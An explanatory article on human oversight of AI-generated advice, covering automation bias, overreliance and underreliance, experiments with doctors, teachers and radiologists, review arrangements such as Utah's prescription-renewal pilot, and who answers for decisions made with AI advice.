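# Human oversight of AI-generated decisions: who decides, who answers for the result, and when to consult experts and primary sources

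## What it means to decide with AI advice

Human oversight of AI-generated decisions means keeping a person in charge of a choice that an AI system has helped to prepare. A doctor exercises it when she approves or refuses a prescription that software has recommended, and a recruiter does so when he reads applications that a program has ranked. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems in high-risk uses such as hiring and health care. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge it by whether harms become rarer and less severe.

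Most decisions made with AI advice are small. For example, a shop owner fourteen months into a three-year rental contract for a coffee machine uploads the contract to a chatbot and asks whether she can end it early. The reply is that clause 9 lets her do so on thirty days' written notice. If she reads clause 9, she finds that the right to give notice begins only after a minimum term of twenty-four months. Even after reading it, she still has to decide whether to keep paying for another ten months, offer the supplier a sum to release her, or ask a solicitor whether the minimum term binds her at all.

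Producing the advice, checking it and making the choice are separate jobs. The chatbot produced the advice in seconds. Checking it takes access to the contract and enough legal knowledge to notice what a minimum term does. Choosing depends more on knowing the business, such as how much coffee she sells and whether she will need this supplier again. In the shop, one person does both. A hospital may split the work among several people or give one person two roles at once. Gaube and colleagues use the case of a radiologist who works with a diagnostic tool and also overrules it. It is easy to assign someone to choose and forget to assign anyone to check, so a manager may sign fifty recommendations in an afternoon without checking any of them.

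### Terms

An AI adviser is an AI system whose output a person uses to help make a decision. The arbiter, here the shop owner, is the person who weighs advice from AI systems and people and makes the final choice. A domain expert has the training, and often the licence, to judge the matter without the AI's help. In this case, that could be a solicitor who handles commercial contracts. A primary source is the original document, record or data that a claim is based on. For the claim about clause 9, that is the signed contract, not the chatbot's summary of it.

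Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output without checking it, or despite having evidence against it. The shop owner shows it if she reads the words "minimum term" and sends her notice anyway because the chatbot's reply was so definite. The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is doing something wrong because the system advised it, as when she gives notice, stops paying, and owes ten months' rent. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the contract renews for another three years unless she objects by a certain date, and she misses the date because the chatbot's reply didn't mention renewal. Checking every line of the reply against the contract would not have helped her here, because no line was about renewal.

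Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, as she does when she sends the notice. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice, as she would if the chatbot rightly told her that a price rise entitles her to leave, but she did not believe it and went on paying. Both terms describe how someone responded to advice, whereas automation bias is a habit of mind that may or may not have caused the response. An arbiter who opened the contract, read clause 9 carefully and misunderstood it has relied on bad advice after an honest check. Telling her to be more careful would do little good, because she needed a solicitor.

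Most of this vocabulary comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where designers had automated whatever they could and left a human operator to watch for trouble, even though the automatic system was there because it did the job better than the operator. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka tested such concerns in experiments. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task. Students with a computer aid missed far more of the six events the aid failed to announce than students without one. A study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that those who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation made fewer errors. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation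 "misuse". Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), linked automation bias to complacency, in which people monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention.

### Three ways to divide the work

In the most familiar arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides. The coffee-machine contract is one example. A more formal one is a pilot programme in Utah, where since January 2026 a chatbot called Doctronic has taken patients' requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request during the pilot's first phase. The person deciding must pay attention to each case, know enough to judge it and have the authority to refuse. They also see the AI's answer early,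 and people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its decision before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists this effect, known as anchoring, among the obstacles to oversight.

The early Utah figures look good, but they measure how often doctors agreed with the software. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they relied on information the AI system had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask a patient about a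 new symptom, the doctor would not see the symptom either, and the shared omission would count as agreement.

In another arrangement, the person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person settles disagreements. A hospital could ask a radiologist to check a head scan for bleeding and record a finding before seeing the software's result. Only cases where the two disagree would go to a senior colleague. This prevents the radiologist from anchoring on the software's answer, but it saves little of the radiologist's time, because they must do the whole job unaided. The senior colleague has to examine the scan too, since siding with the software or the radiologist out of habit would not settle the disagreement on its merits. The senior colleague also won't see cases where the radiologist and the software make the same mistake.

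The remaining possibility is that the AI decides and people review a sample. Utah plans to reach this arrangement in stages. According to the contract summary in Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision afterwards, and then they review 5–10% of cases each month. Fierce Healthcare instead describes the middle stage as a 10% sample. About seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, though Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

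Reviewing a sample differs from approving a prescription because the patient may have been taking the drug for weeks by the time the reviewer sees a bad renewal. The reviewer can estimate how often the system goes wrong, notice when that rate changes, and get somebody to alter the system or switch it off. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as opposed to real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs. If the software handles 1,000 renewals in a month and gets ten of them wrong, a random 5% sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of the ten, and a 10% sample has about a 35% chance. A month with no errors in the sample is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe. Individual patients need other safeguards. In Utah, the software refers cases to a doctor when it is uncertain, and pharmacists may send any renewal to one.

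Policies often describe these arrangements as human in the loop, human on the loop or human in command, which *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists as the usual terms. Roughly, a person in the loop acts on each decision, a person on the loop watches and can step in, and a person in command decides whether and how to use the system at all. But usage is loose. Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to several separate traditions. In aviation, the person was there to prevent harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorise an action; and in machine learning, to give feedback from which the system could learn. A promise to keep a human in the loop therefore does not specify what that person sees or when they can still stop an action.

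### Why better models change the checker's job

People who use AI advice now have more to check. According to Mitchell and colleagues, older systems mostly gave a single output, such as a risk score, while a language model gives pages of text or code, often with no single correct answer to compare them with. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) described systems that could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but failed at some simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in an image. By August 2026 Mitchell and colleagues were writing about agents, AI systems that carry out many steps of a task with little human direction and take actions faster than their users can meaningfully review them.

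As models improve, errors become rarer, which benefits the people affected but makes it harder for the checker to stay alert. Someone who reviews forty outputs a day will see about four wrong ones daily if the system errs once in ten times, but only about one a week if it errs once in two hundred. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Reading a memo is more engaging than watching a dial, so the half-hour figure does not apply directly to office work. She also observed that operators do not monitor a system well once it has run acceptably for a long time, which fits office work better. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people seldom have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

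Better models also make the checker less likely to be right when she disagrees. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by psychologists and legal scholars, gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly, and discusses how often the doctors could tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones. The table illustrates the difficulty for 1,000 cases, with the doctor's accuracy fixed at 80% and the system's rising. It assumes that each case has only two possible answers and that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the system's.

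| Accuracy of the AI system | AI wrong, doctor right | AI right, doctor wrong | Both wrong | Share of disagreements in which the doctor is right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 240 | 140 | 60 | 63% |
| 90% | 80 | 180 | 20 | 31% |
| 95% | 40 | 190 | 10 | 17% |

A doctor who overrules the weakest system at every disagreement does more good than harm. An equally skilled doctor who does the same with the 90% system fixes 80 errors and introduces 180. Real doctors overrule selectively. They may be surer of some diagnoses than of others, or know something about the patient that was never entered into the system, so they can still improve on its results if they know which of their disagreements to trust. The "both wrong" column matters for the arrangement with separate judgments because nobody sends those cases to the senior colleague.

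Wrong answers from AI now look much like right ones. Bainbridge thought that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but language models often produce hallucinations, false or invented content presented as fact, in the same even prose as everything else. Mitchell and colleagues report that users take a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. In the shop example, the reply is wrong, but its citation of clause 9 is reassuring because the clause exists and does deal with notice.

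Users cannot judge some answers at all. Bainbridge described this problem in control rooms. If a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, she asked, on what basis is the human supposed to accept or reject its decisions? She called the monitor's task impossible. The shop owner, who asked the chatbot because she does not know contract law, has a milder version of the same problem. She can confirm that clause 9 exists and compare its wording with the reply, but she cannot judge whether a court would enforce the minimum term, and rereading the reply will not help her. Experts meet the same limit at the edge of their field. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced programmer who relies too much on an AI agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language.

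Agents make checking even harder because their advice comes in several steps. An agent with access to the shop's email could read the rental contract, draft the notice and send it, asking for the owner's approval at several points. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Effort also affects whether people correct an error they can see. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction meant extra work.

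## How often people miss errors in AI output

Doctors in Pakistan followed wrong AI advice even after a 20-hour course on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors, run between June and August 2025. All of them had taken the course, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical references. Half the doctors had error-free recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six.

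Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Under the scoring scheme in *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's public registration in the AEA RCT Registry, participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, their final choice and sensible next steps. Participating doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the set with errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% of the time with the flawed set.

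These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole gap comes from the other three, where doctors with wrong advice would have scored about 62% and doctors with right advice about 85%. Even that gap may understate how much the errors misled the doctors who read them, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

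The trial had no group of doctors working without AI. The comparison group had correct advice, so the gap between the groups mixes two effects: wrong advice may have led doctors away from answers they would have reached alone, and those doctors also lacked the help that correct advice gave the others. The estimated scores were 85% with correct advice and 62% with wrong advice, a gap of 23 points. If the same doctors would have scored 75% alone, ten of those points come from the missing help and thirteen from harm done by the wrong advice. If they would have scored 62% alone, all 23 points come from the missing help and none from harm.

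An earlier trial in Pakistan suggests that the benefit of AI help could be large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors trained to use AI worked through up to six written cases, also in 75 minutes. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Doctors with AI help scored 84.9% in the later trial, so the cases, the doctors or the quality of the advice must have differed. The 42.6% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how doctors in the later trial would have scored without AI. But the earlier result makes it quite possible that doctors given flawed advice in the later trial did no worse than they would have done with no AI.

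This limit matters to a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a chatbot, because it needs to know how doctors score without one. A hospital that already uses a chatbot can still use the trial to learn how much lower doctors score when the chatbot is wrong than when it is right.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

People also follow bad advice from other people. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether people treat an AI system's mistakes differently by keeping the mistake the same and changing only its stated source. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A random half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI system had.

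The mark was always 5, which was wrong in both versions. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right, so the fair mark was 2. Each teacher had a list showing which answers were correct, so working out the fair mark took little more than counting. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the difference between a teacher's mark and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3 points.

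In the harsh version, the average gap was 1.38 points under the colleague label and 1.58 under the AI label, a raw difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. The main reported figure, 22%, comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics and puts the difference at 0.30 points. By either measure, the teachers were more willing to let an unfairly low mark stand when they thought a machine had produced it.

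Most of the uncorrected error also appeared when teachers believed that a colleague had made the mistake, though. Their marks were still 1.38 points from the fair mark on average, nearly half of the original three-point error. Some may have had reasons, since several told the researchers that they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when grading. But a suggested mark seems to influence people whoever suggests it, and the AI label somewhat strengthened that influence.

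For lenient marks, the average gap was 1.93 points under the colleague label and 1.81 under the AI label, which was not a statistically significant difference. The confidence interval, from −0.63 to 0.41 points after adjustment, is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. An analysis of both versions together gives better evidence that direction matters, because the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

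The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technological skills highly. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou calls it "concerning" that the people pushing AI into schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. But the paper's confidence intervals overlap for some of these groups, and Goulas and colleagues ask readers to treat differences between them cautiously. A school that let only its older teachers review AI marks would be relying on weak evidence.

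### Errors among image specialists

Specialists who interpret images sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing an AI's prediction. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over fifteen years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images with a real AI system's predictions shown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test that guides cancer treatment.

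In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. The change corrected the expert's mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one in the other 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of the aided estimates, a share the researchers call the automation bias rate.

The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had started out wrong. The share must be higher among estimates where the expert started out right and the AI was wrong. However, some of the 7% may be due to chance. People who estimate the same image twice seldom give the same figure, so an expert whose first estimate was 23% might have crossed the threshold without any AI. The experiment had no second unaided round to measure how often that happens.

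Rosbach and colleagues also found that AI support made the experts' estimates more accurate overall. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But when experts crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, which a laboratory that tracked only the average error would have missed.

An older experiment on mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, found far higher error rates. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

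| Radiologists' experience | Wrong ratings when the suggestion was right | Wrong ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% |

Experience mattered a good deal when the suggestions were wrong but hardly at all when they were right. Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the images with wrong suggestions wrong. Like the trial in Pakistan, this experiment compares right advice with wrong advice, so it does not show how many of the twelve images the radiologists would have misjudged without advice.

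*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* adds a comparison with unaided readers, though for a different task. Nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI. In some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each group made only 30 readings of such scans, so one unusual reader could shift the result, but the pattern matches the mammography experiment.

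AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a further study, from Milan, in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. These experiments don't establish a general rate for missed AI errors. The figures range from 7% to 80%, partly because the tasks differ in difficulty and partly because the researchers use different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues count only right answers that turned wrong, as a share of all answers. Dratsch and colleagues count every wrong rating given alongside a wrong suggestion, whatever the cause.

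### Why people accept wrong output

Researchers have proposed several causes for missed errors, and the evidence for them is uneven. One proposed cause is limited attention, and the most direct evidence on it comes from eye-tracking. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme as they read 60 mammograms, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers alone and 39% with AI, and the extra misses are classed as omission errors.

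The readers' eyes also settled less often in those images, 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 without. This is consistent with people searching less carefully when the software marks nothing, but a fall of about 6% seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the detections. The readers may have looked at cancers and dismissed them because the software had not marked them, which would make judgement as much of a problem as attention.

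Focusing on the areas AI flags can lead radiologists to miss cancers it didn't flag, but it can also help them find the ones it did. In a 2025 study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that the radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI than without.

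People may also miss errors because they expect the source to be accurate. They follow a source more readily when they think it is usually right, which is sensible except when the source is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues started by giving radiologists ten correct suggestions, enough to create such an expectation, but every radiologist got the same ten, so the experiment cannot isolate their effect. Goulas and colleagues asked teachers to rate the source of the mark. In the harsh version, they linked about 73% of the AI label's effect to how able the teachers thought the source was. Teachers may see a strict mark as a sign of a competent marker.

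That finding should be treated with caution. The teachers gave their ratings after they had marked the exercise, and may have been justifying what they had just done. The paper's results are also hard to reconcile. The mediation analysis links the AI label to higher perceived ability in the harsh version, but in the descriptive results teachers rated the algorithm below the human colleague in both versions. Goulas and colleagues treat the analysis as suggestive. Their survey at the end of the experiment gives another reason not to rely on what people say about AI, because the teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all, yet they deferred to its harsh marks.

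Errors should be harder to catch when they are rare, for the reason Bainbridge gave about operators whose system has long run well. The experiments here barely test this directly, because none compared a system that errs often with one that errs rarely, and wrong advice was common in all of them. In the eye-tracking study, 14 of the 60 cases were cancers that the AI had missed, or 233 per 1,000. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that a large Swedish screening trial found five or six cancers per 1,000 women. If an AI system missed one cancer in five, a reader would see about one of these misses in every 1,000 mammograms. A reader who has seen hundreds of correct results in a row may be less watchful than the volunteers were.

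Time pressure had mixed effects in the pathology experiment. Rosbach and colleagues gave the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Experts abandoned a right answer for a wrong AI prediction 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. In those cases, however, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. The experts also generally moved further towards the AI's figure under time pressure. Nineteen cases in each condition are too few to settle whether time pressure makes such mistakes more frequent. Some earlier experiments found that people relied on automation more under time pressure, while others found that they relied on it less.

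Following advice also saves effort. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This fits the experiment in which participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. A fact-checker with fifty claims to check does well to spend less time on those where the AI is confident, provided that the AI is more accurate when it is more confident. Access to AI doesn't always make people quicker, though. In the earlier Pakistani trial, doctors spent about ten minutes on each case with or without a language model.

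The last proposed cause is diffused responsibility, where the reviewer feels that the system, or whoever bought it, will answer for the result. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on organisations that use algorithmic decision support, argues that mental shortcuts make it easy for people to hand responsibility to an automated system, and that people who expect to account for a decision examine it more thoroughly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites evidence that social accountability reduces automation bias, and notes that this is relevant to judges, whose decisions are public.

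The evidence that accountability helps is thinner than the idea's popularity suggests. In the teachers' experiment, ratings of the source's responsibility accounted for about 47% of the effect for harsh marks, but teachers gave these ratings afterwards, which is also a weakness of the ability ratings. The percentages for responsibility and ability come from separate calculations and overlap, so they should not be added. In Mosier and colleagues' study, pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors, but carefulness may explain both. If accountability does help, a manager can increase it more easily than a reviewer's attention span, by recording who accepted each recommendation and asking them to explain a sample.

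### People also reject correct advice

Reviewers also make mistakes when they trust AI too little, and several experiments found more distrust than deference. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that giving professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own assessments, although both came largely from the same image. Information about the patient that the AI did not have helped them more than the predictions did.

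The fact-checkers who cut their effort when the AI was confident also gave its predictions too little weight overall. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, one of the researchers gave two possible reasons: people may think the AI is less accurate than it is, which the researchers call AI neglect, or they may think too highly of their own information. Overconfidence in their own information explained most of the underweighting among the fact-checkers, so training that taught them only how accurate the AI was would not have corrected most of it.

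Doctors show a similar pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who could use GPT-4 with doctors who had only conventional resources. According to Sánchez, the two groups scored 76% and 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some doctors with access may have rejected a correct answer from GPT-4, and others may have asked it too narrow a question to get one. In the earlier Pakistani trial, AI help made a large difference, but the model alone still scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who used it.

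It may seem odd that people trust AI too much in one experiment and too little in the next, but a single habit can produce both errors. Psychologists who study advice-taking often describe a final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

The weight w is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. In the pathology experiment, the experts averaged about 0.5 on a similar measure. Suppose an expert first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees an AI prediction of 40% and settles on 30%. The same change underuses good advice if the true figure is 40% and spoils a correct estimate if it is 20%.

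The expert cannot reliably tell good predictions from poor ones. Rosbach and colleagues found that their experts had some of this ability, since they moved less towards poor predictions than towards good ones, but they still moved towards the poor ones. Telling such a reviewer to trust AI less would lower w for good and poor predictions alike, so the reviewer would accept fewer errors but disregard more correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group was less prone to automation bias. It concluded that reducing this bias does not automatically reduce the opposite one, an aversion to algorithms.

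People may also follow advice when it matches what they already believe, a pattern called selective adherence. Researchers tested this in three experiments on public-sector decisions. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. In the first experiment, an algorithm's prediction influenced participants about as much as a human expert's. In the second, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes. This effect was about as strong for human advice as for algorithmic advice.

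The selective pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. It took place shortly after a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to bias. If so, the risk of selective adherence depends on reviewers' recent experience and may return as the memory fades. An auditor can look for it by comparing how often reviewers accept unfavourable recommendations about different groups in cases of similar merit, since the overall acceptance rate would not show the difference.

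### Agreement with AI is not proof of bias

Agreement rates, such as the 91% from the Utah pilot, are the easiest figures to collect, but they are a poor measure of whether people are checking. If an AI system is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, three reviewers can each agree with it 90 times yet differ on two measures. One is the catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer corrects. The other is the number of false overrides, in which a reviewer replaces a correct AI output with a wrong one.

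| Reviewer | AI errors corrected | AI errors accepted | False overrides | Agreement with the AI | Correct final decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 100 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 90 |
| C | 0 of 10 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 80 |

Reviewer A is perfect, B adds nothing to the system's accuracy, and C makes it worse. All three would look equally good to anyone who saw only their agreement rates. A reviewer who never looked at the AI's answer would also agree with it often. If this reviewer is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's, both will be right in 81 of 100 cases and both wrong in one, so they will agree in 82.

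Agreement with an AI error doesn't prove that the AI caused the mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, classed a response as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, but some trainees might have chosen the same wrong answer alone. The resulting overcount can be large. In the aneurysm study, very experienced readers failed to call 37% of scans unremarkable when the AI had falsely marked them, and the same share when they read without AI. Counting matching errors would attribute the readings made with AI to bias, even though the rate was no higher than without it.

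To measure the effect of advice, a researcher needs to know what people would have decided without it. They can record each person's own answer before showing the advice, as Rosbach and colleagues did, or give a comparable group no advice. An organisation can do either with a modest sample of its own cases. It also needs a correct answer for each case from a source other than the AI and the reviewer, or it cannot tell whether a reviewer who overrode the AI fixed an error or rejected a correct answer.

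### From the experiments to everyday work

Planting errors lets researchers know which answers are wrong, but a real system makes its own kinds of mistakes, perhaps in cases that people also find hard. Goulas and colleagues checked that their wrong marks resembled those ChatGPT-4o produced, but they also gave teachers a list that made the fair mark easy to find. Few real reviewers have such a list. Without one, they might defer to the AI more or study the work more closely.

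The pathology and eye-tracking experiments used the mistakes of real AI systems, which avoids this difficulty. But Taib and colleagues deliberately filled their set with cases that the software had got wrong. On 14 healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, readers still did better with it than without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers correctly cleared a median of 39% of these women with AI and 21% without. In one case, six of ten readers marked a suspicious area when they worked alone, and only two did with AI, although the software had put three marks on the image. These readers had much more trouble noticing a missing mark than dismissing a false one.

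Most of the sessions were short. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes, and each Greek teacher reviewed one exercise. Nobody had months to learn where a particular system tends to fail, or to grow bored with checking it. Longer use may also change people's own skill. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who had routinely used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI could explain the fall.

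Written cases also leave out the work of questioning the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence comes from fixed texts or structured tasks. Somebody has already selected the relevant facts in a fixed text, and every doctor reads the same ones. During a consultation, an AI suggestion may arrive while the doctor is still asking questions. A wrong suggestion could steer those questions, and the doctor might never hear the symptom that would have revealed the error.

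The models in these trials are old by the standards of late 2026. Qazi and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o in their first trial, and Goh and colleagues used GPT-4. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of warnings about AI advice, used ChatGPT-5.1 but again planted errors in three of six cases. A better model changes how wrong advice reads. In ordinary use it also changes how often doctors see wrong advice, but when errors are planted, the researchers set that frequency.

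The number of wrong decisions that get through is the number of errors the system makes multiplied by the share that reviewers miss, plus any correct outputs they wrongly override. Suppose an older system errs in 100 of 1,000 cases and its reviewers miss 40% of the errors, so 40 get through. A newer system errs in 10 of 1,000 cases, but its reviewers have grown less watchful and miss 70%, so seven get through. The newer system's reviewers are worse at catching errors, but fewer people are harmed by uncorrected ones. The experiments estimate only the share of errors that people miss, under conditions where errors are common. To work out how many errors its reviewers let through, an organisation first has to measure its system's error rate on its own cases.

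## Who is responsible for a decision made with AI advice

When a reviewer misses a wrong recommendation, somebody bears the loss, and the people involved often disagree about who should answer for it. Philosophers since Aristotle have generally set two conditions for holding someone responsible. The person must have known, or been reasonably able to find out, what they were doing and what might result. They must also have had enough control to act differently.

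These conditions apply best to blame. Liability, the legal obligation to pay for harm, can fall on someone who deserves no blame. A company whose heater catches fire may owe compensation even if it tested the heater carefully. A duty is a task that someone takes on beforehand, such as checking a figure against the ledger. A hospital may rightly pay for an error that was no doctor's fault, and the error may have happened because nobody had the duty to check.

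### Knowledge and control, party by party

The user normally knows the stakes best and makes the final choice. The shop owner with the coffee-machine contract knows how ten months' rent would affect her business, and she decides whether to send the notice. She doesn't know contract law or how often the chatbot misreads clauses, but only some of that ignorance excuses her. She could have read clause 9 in two minutes, so she is responsible if she didn't. She couldn't judge the legal force of the minimum term herself, but she could have recognised that and asked a solicitor.

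A domain expert has the knowledge the user lacks but may have little control. The doctors in the Utah pilot, for instance, could not weigh a symptom the chatbot had never asked about. Experts who have the authority to overrule an AI may also find it too risky to use. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about tools that predict reoffending. Many did not think the tools especially reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. The paper also describes how doctors who prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, may be flagged as overprescribers and could even lose their licences.

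The deployer controls most of the conditions under which people check the AI's recommendations. It picks the system, sets each reviewer's workload and decides whether anyone measures errors. If it sets the workload too high, it has in effect decided that most recommendations will go unchecked. The deployer can also measure how often the system errs on the cases it handles there, which a single reviewer cannot easily do, so ignorance of the error rate is a poor excuse for a deployer that never measured it.

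The developer knows how it trained and tested the system and can change it for every user at once, but it seldom knows the individual case. Unless the user says so, it cannot tell whether a question about notice periods comes from a law student or from someone about to stop paying rent. The developer is therefore better placed to answer for patterns than for single decisions, for instance if it hid a known weakness or advertised the system for work it does badly.

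### Duties for an adviser that nobody can sue

People can give an AI adviser duties in the sense that they can specify what its output must contain and test whether it does. The output should include how uncertain the answer is, its sources, and when the user needs an expert. In the coffee-machine case, a reply that met these requirements would have quoted clause 9 in full and recommended that the owner consult a solicitor before stopping payment. A developer can train a model to meet these requirements, a deployer can write them into its instructions, and either can check a sample of replies.

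If a reply leaves out the warning, nobody can sue or fine the AI system. It has no money to pay damages, courts don't recognise it as a party, and it has no licence to revoke. Engineers can retrain or withdraw it, but that does not compensate the shop owner. A person or company therefore needs to be responsible for each duty given to an AI adviser if the system fails to perform it.

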